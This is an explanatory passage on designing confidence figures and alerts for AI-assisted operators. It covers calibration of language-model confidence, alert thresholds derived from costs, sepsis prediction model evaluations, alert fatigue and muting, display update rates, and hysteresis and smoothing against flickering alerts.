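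Base models, trained only to predict text, usually have well-calibrated token probabilities. The later training that turns a base model into an instruction-following assistant makes these probabilities less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-trained versions of six open models on exam questions. Instruction training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 points but raised calibration error by about 16. The error rose from 6 to 11 points for a large Llama model and from 6 to 42 points for a small Gemma model.

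The confidence figure also depends on the prompt that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models and measured their token probabilities after different prompts. The average probability was 15 percent after the bare question and 73 percent after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the choice of prompt determined whether token probabilities or the model's own statements of confidence looked better calibrated. A designer should therefore test the figure with the exact prompt that operators will use.

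Asking the model for a percentage is easier, and it works with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities, but the results vary widely between models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Guessing at random and always stating 25 percent confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

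Larger models generally did better in that test, and so did models that reason at length before answering. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern. In five reasoning models, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual chance of being right, compared with 0.48 in the other models. However, the correlation can be high even if every confidence figure is 15 points too high.

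Strong models can be overconfident on work that resembles an operator's. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents and ran each question three times. GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all of its answers a confidence of 90 percent or more. Its stated confidence in those answers averaged about 98 percent, but about 82 percent of them were right. Claude Fable 5's accuracy on its most confident answers was within 5 points of its stated confidence. The automatic grader sometimes marked correct answers as wrong because of their wording, so the true overconfidence may be smaller. Newer versions have replaced both models, so designers should test the version they plan to use.

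Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models gave an answer a higher confidence percentage when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message, by an average of 18 percentage points. Developers can reduce this overconfidence by pasting the answer into a new message, as if the user had written it, and asking for the percentage there.

The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence figure. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that this share is well calibrated when base models answer directly. They argue that this happens because training penalises wrong predictions of text. If a model put 70 percent of its probability on answers that were right 60 percent of the time, a simple adjustment would improve its predictions, and training tends to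 find such adjustments. This works only if the model can predict early on which answer it will reach. The share was no longer well calibrated when base models reasoned step by step before answering, or after instruction training.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether instruction-trained models are right when their repeated answers agree, using 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. Repeating a question removes random mistakes, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Step-by-step reasoning helped the instruction-trained models, unlike the base models, and cut the calibration error of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini from 30 to 22 points.

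Ding also compared all three kinds of figure on the same 50 questions. Agreement had a calibration error of 30 points, the model's statements 32, and a token-based figure 39. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance, so the evidence doesn't support a general ranking of the three methods. Agreement takes the most computation because the model has to answer every question many times.

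### Whether better calibration improves decisions

Nizri and colleagues tested whether people act differently when scores are calibrated. In the rain experiment, 150 people each saw 20 forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan experiment, 175 people each judged 20 applications, saw the system's estimated chance of repayment, and could then change their decision. Participants in both experiments learned the real outcome after each case and rated their trust in the system.

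The researchers divided the participants among five versions of the system. One showed the original scores and another showed the recalibrated scores. Two others adjusted these scores using prospect theory, a theory of how people choose under risk, which holds that people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. For example, if people treat 90 percent as 80, the adjusted system shows 90 percent when the true chance is 80. The fifth version showed outcomes unrelated to its predictions.

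Recalibration alone made no clear difference. Trust ratings were about the same for every version except the random one, and decisions followed the recalibrated scores about as closely as the original ones. When the researchers both recalibrated and adjusted the scores, decisions followed them more closely.

This is weaker evidence against calibration than it seems. The original scores were off by only 6 to 9 points on average, and each version had just 30 or 35 participants. The main measure was the correlation between people's decisions and the system's predictions. That correlation would not change if everyone became equally more cautious at every score, and it shows how closely people follow the system rather than how often they decide well. The adjustment also makes the displayed numbers deliberately wrong, which would mislead an operator who had learned to read them literally.

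Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, give a reason why even perfect calibration may not be enough. Operators have information of their own, and they naturally give more weight to a higher score. Suppose a doctor should order a test whenever the chance of disease is above 30 percent. Before seeing the machine's score, she is either doubtful or fairly sure that the patient has the disease. The outcomes for 200 patients might be:

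| Machine's score | Doctor's own view | Patients | With the disease | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Doubtful | 75 | 30 | 40 percent |
| 50 percent | Fairly sure | 25 | 20 | 80 percent |
| 70 percent | Doubtful | 25 | 5 | 20 percent |
| 70 percent | Fairly sure | 75 | 65 | 87 percent |

The scores of 50 and 70 percent are both perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's own view is informative. Yet when she is doubtful, patients scored at 70 percent are less likely to be ill than those scored at 50. This could happen if contaminated samples raise some of the scores and only the doctor knows about the contamination. Her best policy when doubtful is to test the patients scored at 50 percent and not those scored at 70, which the scores alone would not suggest.

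Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose recalibrating the score separately for each level of the operator's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. The doubtful doctor would then see 40 and 20 percent instead of 50 and 70. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence shifts toward the AI's once they see it, so she would have to record hers before seeing the score. The designer would also need enough outcomes at each level of her confidence to recalibrate the score.

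*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a card game that tested whether an AI's confidence figure is more useful when it fits people's own confidence. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. The player then saw a calibrated AI estimate and could change the guess. By biasing which cards players saw, the researchers made players' confidence fit the AI's well in two groups and badly in a third, with about 100 people in each. Among players who first guessed the less common colour in the pile, those in the well-matched groups switched to the more common one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the badly matched group. Worse calibration can't explain this difference, because the badly matched group had the lowest measured calibration error of the three.

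But the groups also saw different selections of cards, which may account for part of the difference. A fourth group allows a fairer comparison, because its cards were biased in the same way as the badly matched group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI estimates to players' confidence. This group chose the better colour only about 2 percentage points more often than the badly matched group, and the evidence for the gain was strong only when players' first guess was already right.

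Matching may help partly because it makes learning easier. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026), a mathematical follow-up, shows that when a person's confidence fits the machine's, they need to learn only one cut-off score for each level of their own confidence. With four levels and 100 possible scores, they learn four cut-offs instead of the right action for up to 400 combinations.

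None of these experiments shows that recalibration alone leads to much better decisions. Designers still need it to calculate things such as how many false alarms a given alert threshold will produce.

### When no sound figure exists

If nobody has tested a confidence figure, the designer should usually withhold it. An operator who sees "87 percent" will reasonably assume that someone measured it. The designer can still show the output, with evidence the operator can check and a note that its reliability is unknown, so that the operator does not take the missing number to mean the output is certain.

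If the test shows that the scores rank cases correctly but there are too few outcomes to support exact percentages, the designer can show coarser grades. In the first table, outputs marked 60 percent were right 58 percent of the time and those marked 80 percent were right 65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Merging these two groups gives a lower grade in which 304 of 500 outputs were right, or about 6 in 10. The remaining outputs form an upper grade in which 440 of 500 were right, or about 9 in 10. The test supports both of these approximate rates, and the designer can repeat it as new outcomes arrive.

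The system can also abstain from answering when its confidence is below a cut-off. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects whether it answers. Developers may have to build in abstention themselves. None of the six models in Sánchez's test declined to answer a question, although the scoring did not reward abstaining.

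Abstention helps only if the confidence figure separates right answers from wrong ones, and Ding's results show that how well it does so can vary widely. On the science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52 percent of the time. If it had answered only when at least 80 percent of its attempts agreed, it would have skipped 23 percent of the questions and still been wrong on 48 percent of the rest. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the same rule would have cut the error rate from 42 to 28 percent, but it would have skipped 41 percent of the questions. At that rate, if an operator needs ten minutes for each skipped question, every 100 questions will add almost seven hours of work, and the designer has to allow for that time in the attention budget before setting the cut-off.

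## Choosing which outputs interrupt

Once designers know how often events follow each score, they must decide which scores should interrupt someone. A 5 percent chance of a deadly infection may justify calling a nurse away from another patient, while a 60 percent chance of a late delivery may not. This depends on how much harm a needless interruption does and how much a timely response prevents.

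### Setting the alert threshold

Let *C* be the cost of a needless alert, including the time someone spends checking it and the harm from any unnecessary action. Let *L* be the loss that a true alert avoids, minus the cost of responding. If the probability of the event is *p*, an alert saves *pL* on average and wastes (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worth sending when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

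*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the alert threshold. Suppose a hospital decides that one early treatment is worth 19 needless checks. Then *C* is 1, *L* is 19 and the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. Of the alerts sent at exactly 5 percent, 19 in 20 will be false, and the benefit of the one early treatment will equal the burden of the 19 needless checks. If an early treatment were worth only four needless checks, the threshold would be 20 percent. A designer who picks 50 percent because it means "more likely than not" is assuming that an early treatment is worth only one needless check.

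Each action needs its own threshold. The soldier with the drone loses little by taking cover needlessly, so even a low score may justify making his tablet vibrate. A needless strike could kill three shepherds, so its threshold must be far higher.

*L* is easy to overestimate because it covers only the harm the alert can prevent. If a doctor has already started antibiotics, an alert about the same patient prevents almost no harm, however accurate it is. The same is true of an alert that arrives too late for anyone to act.

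### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose a system checks 1,000 patients for a condition that 2 percent of them have. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, is 80 percent, and it raises a false alarm for 10 percent of patients without the condition. It therefore flags 16 of the 20 patients who have the condition and 98 of the 980 who don't. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is 16 out of 114, or 14 percent. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff will spend 19 hours on them, or about 71 minutes per case detected.

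The low base rate causes this. If 20 percent of the patients had the condition, the same system would produce 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, so two-thirds of its alerts would be true.

"False alarm rate" can mean the share of healthy patients who trigger an alert, which is 10 percent here, or the share of alerts that are false, which is 86 percent. A vendor can truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 10 percent even though most of the alerts nurses receive are false.

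Raising the threshold removes false alerts and some true ones. Suppose that at a higher threshold the system's sensitivity falls to 60 percent and it flags only 4 percent of healthy patients. The system then gives 12 true alerts and about 39 false ones. The positive predictive value rises to 24 percent and the checking time falls to eight and a half hours, but the system misses eight patients instead of four.

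To compare the settings, a designer can look at the 63 alerts that the change removes. Four of them were true, or about 6 percent. By the formula, the hospital should keep them if its threshold is 5 percent and drop them if it is 10. Net benefit expresses the same comparison as one number. It is the number of true alerts minus the number of false ones, after multiplying the false ones by *C*/*L*:

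| Needless alerts that one true alert is worth | Threshold from the formula | Net benefit, lower setting | Net benefit, higher setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5 percent | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| 9 | 10 percent | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 20 percent | −8.5 | 2.3 |

In the last row, the lower setting does more harm than having no alerts at all.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

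Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases, and only about 12 percent of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. The chance that it scored a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without sepsis (the area under the curve) was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

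The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it may also have been picking up on what doctors already suspected. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that another team found the model's area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they counted only the scores from before treatment began.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. The new version was better in all four, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients it flagged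 had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old version. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

The 60 percent figure excludes some patients. Epic considers scores from a patient's first hour unreliable until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42 percent of all cases there.

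The share of alerts that are true also depends on what researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, running it silently and without local training. When the researchers judged each stay by its highest score, 14.5 percent of the flagged stays involved sepsis, or about six false alarms for each true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, 4 percent of the alerts were true, or 24 false alarms for each true one. The first count suits a decision made once per stay, such as adding a patient to a watch list. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse receiving the alerts experiences, so designers should use it for the attention budget.

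Hospitals also can't copy each other's thresholds. In the four health systems, the threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk. In their test on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts, no threshold had a positive predictive value above 50 percent. A hospital must find out how often sepsis follows each score before it can apply the formula.

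In their figures, a low threshold caught 82 percent of sepsis cases, and 11 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A higher threshold caught 60 percent of cases, and about 20 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Across all the visits, the higher threshold would flag roughly 25,000 fewer patients, of whom about 1,300, or 5 percent, had sepsis. The lower threshold is therefore worth using only if catching one more case justifies at least 18 needless checks. In their own analysis, Dutta and colleagues similarly found a net benefit only where false alarms did little harm.

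### How operators respond to false alarms and misses

The calculations so far assume that someone answers every alert. People who receive many false alarms may start to discount the warnings, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reviews experiments in which people responded more slowly as the share of true alarms fell. In one of LeClerc's own experiments, volunteers playing road managers got advice on when to salt the roads against ice. The advice was sound, but 25 of its 42 recommendations to salt came before nights that stayed above freezing. On average, participants followed the advice for three nights before abandoning it.

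Some people answer about the same percentage of alerts as are true, a habit called probability matching. If 14 percent of alerts are true, they answer about 14 percent of all alerts. This is a poor strategy when they can't tell true alerts from false ones. In the example with 16 true alerts, someone who answers 14 percent of all alerts at random will catch about two of the true ones. If the average alert is worth answering, the operator should answer all of them, and if it isn't, the system should not send them.

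False alarms don't always have this effect. In field studies that LeClerc reviews, most people who evacuate needlessly before a hurricane say they would evacuate again. Drivers tolerate false alarms better when they can see what caused them, so a display that gives the reason for an alert, such as a rising heart rate after exercise, may preserve some trust even when the alert is false.

Unlike a false alarm, which gives an operator reason to doubt the next alert, a miss gives the operator reason to doubt that all is well when there is no alert. The operator may then go back to watching the raw readings, so a system that misses many events saves the operator less attention, even if nearly all its alerts are true.

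Because of the cry-wolf effect, the best threshold may be higher than the formula gives. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) derives this for weather warnings, assuming that fewer people act on warnings when more of them are false. In the example, the lower setting gives 16 true alerts and the higher one 12. Staff would catch eight cases if they answered half the alerts at the lower setting, and nearly ten if they answered 80 percent at the higher one. The higher setting catches more cases whenever its response rate is more than a third above the lower setting's rate.

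One emergency department's first sepsis alert produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped engaging with it. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes how the team chose a threshold for the replacement to avoid alert fatigue, and accepted that it caught 76 percent of cases instead of the planned 80.

### Raising the threshold or showing the probability

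A designer worried about false alarms can raise the alert threshold, or keep it and show the probability with each alert. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared these options in another version of the road-salting task, which LeClerc's dissertation describes in full. The analysis covered 354 students, who decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving a road unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the best threshold for salting was a 20 percent chance of freezing.

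A computer aid advised each participant when to salt. The researchers varied the probability of freezing at which it did so, and showed that probability to half of those who had the aid. The costs below are averages per night, calculated from the probabilities so that luck with the weather did not affect them:

| Aid advises salting from | Nights advised | Advised needlessly | Freezing nights missed | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
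|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 56 | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20 percent | 45 | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30 percent | 30 | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40 percent | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Participants with only a temperature forecast had average costs of $1,084, while perfect decisions would have cost $920. At the 20 percent threshold, adding the probability saved $59 a night, a little under half of the possible improvement, and participants followed the advice more closely. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent without showing the probability saved only $16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

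The highest false-alarm rate still led to the worst decisions. At the other extreme, participants whose aid advised salting only from 40 percent gave higher trust ratings than those whose aid advised it from 10 percent, though still below the middle of the scale. Yet their decisions matched the advice no more often than the decisions of people without an aid. LeClerc suggests that misses had begun to affect the 40 percent group. Trust ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether people will act on an alert.

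The experiment is good evidence for showing the probability, but weaker evidence that false alarms matter little. Between 53 and 68 percent of the aid's recommendations to salt were unnecessary. That range is narrow and far below the 96 percent that Tuttle and colleagues found for hourly sepsis alerts. The students also had nothing else to do, whereas a nurse with other patients may not have time to weigh a percentage.

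Showing a low probability can also discourage a worthwhile action. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, people who saw a probability of freezing between about 17 and 23 percent salted less often than people who saw only the temperature, although salting was the better choice. Most sepsis alerts have probabilities in or below that range. A designer who shows "8 percent" should also show that 8 percent is enough to act on, for example by adding "check above 5 percent".

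### Ways to interrupt less often

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes two hospital alert systems that differed greatly in how many alerts they sent. At two Duke University hospitals, a system based on a standard vital-signs score sent 175,357 alerts, about four per patient. Some patients triggered more than 100 in a day. Nurses ignored 86 percent of the alerts, and the system made no clear difference to deaths or transfers to intensive care. At the University of California, San Diego, a sepsis model called COMPOSER sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses acknowledged nearly all of them, and deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points.

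The comparison doesn't prove that fewer alerts saved lives. The models also differed, and the San Diego study only compared periods before and after the launch, so mortality may have been falling anyway. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025), a study of 718,000 patients in the British health service, found lower odds of death after three hospital groups introduced sepsis screening. Once the researchers allowed for existing trends, the fall was clear in only two of them.

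Only a better model can remove false alerts without losing true ones. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) lists an early pilot in which COMPOSER combined with a language model caught about 70 percent of sepsis cases, and about a third of the combined system's alerts were true. But most designers have to work with the model they have and choose how to deliver its alerts.

**Graded alerts** interrupt only for the highest risks. In the example of 1,000 patients, the system could interrupt for the 51 alerts above the higher threshold and put the other 63 on a list. That would cut interruptions by 55 percent, but four of the 16 true cases would be noticed only if someone read the list. Grading fails if too many alerts get the top grade, as happened at the Milford Haven refinery. The nearest hospital evidence is about stricter alert criteria, not grades. *Using shared clinical decision support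 to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a hospital whose staff received 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. The hospital replaced the system with a more selective one, which cut the number of alerts by 75 percent and was better accepted by staff.

**Grouping** combines alerts that call for the same action. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports that 34 percent of the 80 trainee doctors who knew of their hospital's sepsis pop-up said nurses had also contacted them about it, so one event had interrupted them twice. A shared record of who has responded could prevent this, but the survey did not test one.

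**Routing by role** sends an alert to the person who can act on it, when they can. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a badly routed alert about a patient's medications, which doctors got if they opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Amusa and colleagues describe a surgical intensive care unit where nurses could use an alert to call a doctor, a pharmacist and the charge nurse to the bedside. The time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 hours to 1.6. The study was small and had no separate control group, and the bedside meeting may have helped more than the alert.

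**Ranked worklists** put the highest-risk patients at the top of a list that staff work through when they have time. The number of staff sets the threshold, because a nurse who can review 12 patients in a shift reviews the top 12. Duke used such a list for another sepsis model, monitored by nurses from its rapid response team, and the rate of completing the recommended treatment steps within three hours doubled. The hospital also trained its staff and reorganised their roles, so the improvement can't be attributed to the list alone. Staff also need something useful they can do for each patient on the list. When Duke listed patients likely to return to hospital after discharge, staff could do something for only about a quarter of them.

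**Passive displays** show a score where staff can look it up, without interrupting anyone. They suit information that can wait, but busy staff may not check them. They also don't necessarily prevent alert fatigue. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described fatigue with passive alerts as well as pop-ups.

These studies used different models in different hospitals, and none compares all the methods directly. Until one does, the best guide is how long the operator has to respond. If the operator must act within minutes, the system has to interrupt. If any time in the shift will do, a worklist is usually better. A passive display is enough for information that only adds context to another decision.

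### When suppression hides true events

Many hospitals also mute repeated alerts about the same patient for several hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of sepsis alerts in all four health systems, though most of the remaining alerts would be false.

Muting can hide a real deterioration. If a nurse responds to an alert at eight in the morning and finds nothing wrong, an eight-hour mute keeps the system silent until four, even if the patient develops sepsis at two. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's area under the curve, judged hour by hour, fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They think this is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger false alarms early on, which then mute the later, correct alerts.

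This is a serious warning about fixed mutes, but the measure may exaggerate the harm. It counts an alert as false if sepsis follows more than eight hours later, although such an alert could still help a nurse by prompting a closer watch on the patient. Leaving every repeat on doesn't solve the problem either, because with 24 false alarms for each true one, staff may start dismissing alerts unread and miss true events anyway.

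Designers can make muting safer by letting an alert break through if the patient's score rises well above the level that triggered the last one. They can also delay the mute until someone records having checked the patient, and keep the current score visible throughout. They should count the events that occur during mutes, because a log of only the alerts staff received omits whatever the mute hid. Neither study tested these safeguards, so hospitals that adopt them should run them silently first, as Tuttle and colleagues did with the model itself.

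Operators also have to understand how to mute an alert. Trainees at the hospital that Hijjawi and Ssentongo surveyed could silence the alert for a time by documenting why a patient didn't need treatment. The screen didn't mention this, and 45 percent of the trainees who knew the alert were unaware that they could suppress it. Only 14 percent of the hospital's trainees answered the survey, so those annoyed by the alert may be overrepresented.

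### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

Hospitals often judge their alerts by the override rate, the share that staff dismiss without following them. For drug interaction warnings, the rate ranges from 49 to 96 percent. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) includes high override rates in its definition of alert fatigue. But fatigue is a change in the person, and staff also override alerts for other reasons.

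Alerts are often wrong. If 14 percent of alerts are true, a nurse with perfect judgement will override the other 86 percent. Suppose two wards each receive the 114 alerts from the earlier example and override 98 of them. Staff on the first ward check each patient and override only the false alerts, so they treat all 16 real cases. Staff on the second override alerts at random and treat about two of them. Both wards have an override rate of 86 percent, but only the second has a problem with how its staff respond.

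Staff may also override an alert because they plan to deal with the problem another way. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined 1,243 alerts that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 60 percent of them. In almost nine out of ten overrides, the reason they selected was a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. The study can't show how many then did so, but repeating a blood pressure reading before changing a prescription is good practice.

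People who dismiss an alert quickly aren't necessarily tired of alerts. Staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue* often saw their mental shortcuts as an efficient way to handle familiar alerts, and many didn't feel tired of alerts when using these shortcuts. But someone who recognises alerts at a glance may misread one that differs from the usual.

Alert fatigue still occurs, and a low override rate doesn't rule it out, because people can also accept alerts without reading them. Approval prompts from AI agents raise the same problem, as a later section discusses. To detect fatigue, a designer can compare how often staff override true and false alerts, and check whether they respond to true alerts more slowly or less often as recent alerts increase. These comparisons are fairest among alerts of similar accuracy, because a system that sends more alerts may also send less accurate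 ones. Identifying true alerts requires later outcomes or a clinician's review of patient records. The review should include a random sample of overridden alerts to find true ones that staff dismissed.

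## Setting how often outputs update

Epic's sepsis model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so a patient gets 384 scores over a four-day hospital stay. Most differ only slightly from the one before, and very few call for a new action. A nurse who saw every change would be distracted by changes that don't matter. If the screen updated only once a shift, she might learn hours late that a patient was getting worse.

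### Four separate rates

A designer can set four rates independently:

- sensing, or how often the system collects new data;
- recomputing, or how often the model produces a new score;
- redrawing, or how often the number on the screen changes;
- notifying, or how often the system interrupts the operator.

The soldier's drone might film at 30 frames a second and score the three men once a second, while his tablet updates the number it shows every five seconds and vibrates once.

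The first three rates determine how old the information is when someone reads it. Suppose a hospital monitor records a patient's heart rate every 5 minutes, the model runs every 15 and the screen refreshes every minute. If the heart rate jumps just after a reading, the change could wait 5 minutes for the next reading, 15 for the model and one for the screen. The total delay is 21 minutes at worst and about half that on average, before any processing time. Refreshing the screen every second would cut the delay by less than a minute, while running the model every 5 minutes would cut it by up to 10.

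Recomputing an output more often than new data arrive achieves little. If a score depends mainly on a daily blood test, a model that runs every minute produces 1,440 scores a day based largely on the same test result.

### How fast a number can change on the screen

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the control rooms of nuclear power plants against its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700). The third revision, published in 2020, advises that a number operators must read reliably should change no more than once a second. A value they watch only to see how fast it is changing, or to get a rough reading, should update two to five times a second to count as real time. Reviewers may still accept a design that departs from these figures.

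People cannot read values that change more than once a second. NRC also ties the maximum rate to the time a user needs to identify and process what has changed. For a confidence score, that includes working out whether the change matters, so most scores should update more slowly than that. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a display for fighter pilots whose aircraft flies itself in a dogfight. The software reassessed the fight several times a second, and Taylor concluded that designers must slow such changes to a speed people can perceive.

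NUREG-0700 gives principles for the age of data but no numeric limits. The system should sample each critical measurement often enough to lose no meaningful information, and the delay between the sensor and the screen should suit the operator's task. A stale number looks like a fresh one, so the designer should show when the system collected the data. If a sensor falls off a patient at 2:00 and the screen refreshes at 2:40, the label "updated 2:40" is misleading because the last reading from the patient is 40 minutes old.

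The guidelines also recommend letting users control the update rate, within the equipment's limits. When an operator pauses a display to read it, the display should clearly show that it is paused, and alerts should continue.

### Stopping an alert from flickering

Suppose the alert threshold is 0.60 and a score runs 0.58, 0.61, 0.59, 0.62, 0.57, 0.63. The score rises past the threshold three times, so the system sends three alerts about what is probably one unchanged situation.

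Hysteresis prevents this by setting a higher threshold for switching an alert on than for switching it off. If the alert switches on at 0.60 and off at 0.50, it fires once, at 0.61, and stays on. The gap should be wider than the score's usual swings when nothing is happening. In this example, the score moves by at most 0.06 from one reading to the next, so a gap of 0.10 is enough.

Hysteresis delays the end of an alert but not its start. An alert that fired at 0.61 will still be on at 0.52. If a second problem begins before the score falls below 0.50, no new alert will sound. A wider gap between the two thresholds makes both effects worse.

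A designer can instead require the score to stay above the threshold for several readings in a row. Requiring three readings delays every alert by two readings, which is two seconds if the model runs every second and half an hour if it runs every 15 minutes. The system will also miss any event that is over before the third reading.

Smoothing replaces each score with an average of recent ones. A moving average gives equal weight to the last few readings. Exponential smoothing adds a fraction of the newest score to the previous smoothed value, as in:

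new smoothed value = 0.2 × latest score + 0.8 × previous smoothed value

The table compares these methods on the six scores above and on a real change, a jump from a steady 0.20 to a steady 0.80. Readings are one minute apart, and the moving average starts once it has five readings.

| Method | Alerts from the six scores | Delay after the real jump |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 0.60 | 3 | None |
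| On at 0.60, off at 0.50 | 1 | None |
| Three readings in a row at 0.60 or above | 0 | 2 minutes |
| Average of the last five readings | 1 | 3 minutes |
| Exponential smoothing, as above | 0 | 4 minutes |

Hysteresis is usually the best method to try first, because it stops repeated alerts without slowing detection. But it can't stop a single false spike from triggering an alert. If such spikes are common, one of the slower methods may be worth the delay.

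Smoothing can also make a probability wrong. At the first reading of 0.80, the exponential method shows 0.32. An operator who reads that as a 32 percent chance will underestimate the danger, even though the model's figure is correct. Designers who smooth a displayed score should test the calibration of the smoothed number, because operators see that one. Designers can also smooth only the signal that triggers the alert and leave the displayed probability alone.

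### A test for needless movement

A score that moves a lot may be noisy, or it may be following a real change in the situation. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test that can help tell these apart. The test compares how much a probability moves with how much uncertainty falls.

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability of an event, including the last change to 0 or 1 when the outcome is known. Uncertainty at any moment is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability at that moment. It is highest at 0.25, when *p* is 0.5, and falls to zero when the outcome is known.

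Suppose the probability changes from *a* to *b*. The movement is (*b* − *a*)², and the fall in uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*) − *b*(1 − *b*). Subtracting the second from the first gives:

(2*a* − 1)(*a* − *b*)

If the forecaster uses all her information, *b* will equal *a* on average, because a forecaster who says 60 percent today but expects to say 70 percent tomorrow should already be saying 70. So *a* − *b* averages zero whatever the value of *a*, and the whole expression does too. The squared change in each move therefore equals, on average, the fall in uncertainty. Over the whole episode, uncertainty falls from *p*(1 − *p*) to zero, where *p* is the starting probability, so the squared changes sum to *p*(1 − *p*) on average.

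If a score starts at 0.2, its squared changes should add up to 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, on average. A score that always moves by 0.1 adds 0.01 each time, so it should take an average of 16 moves to reach 0 or 1. If it typically takes 60, the total is 0.6, nearly four times what the information behind it can justify.
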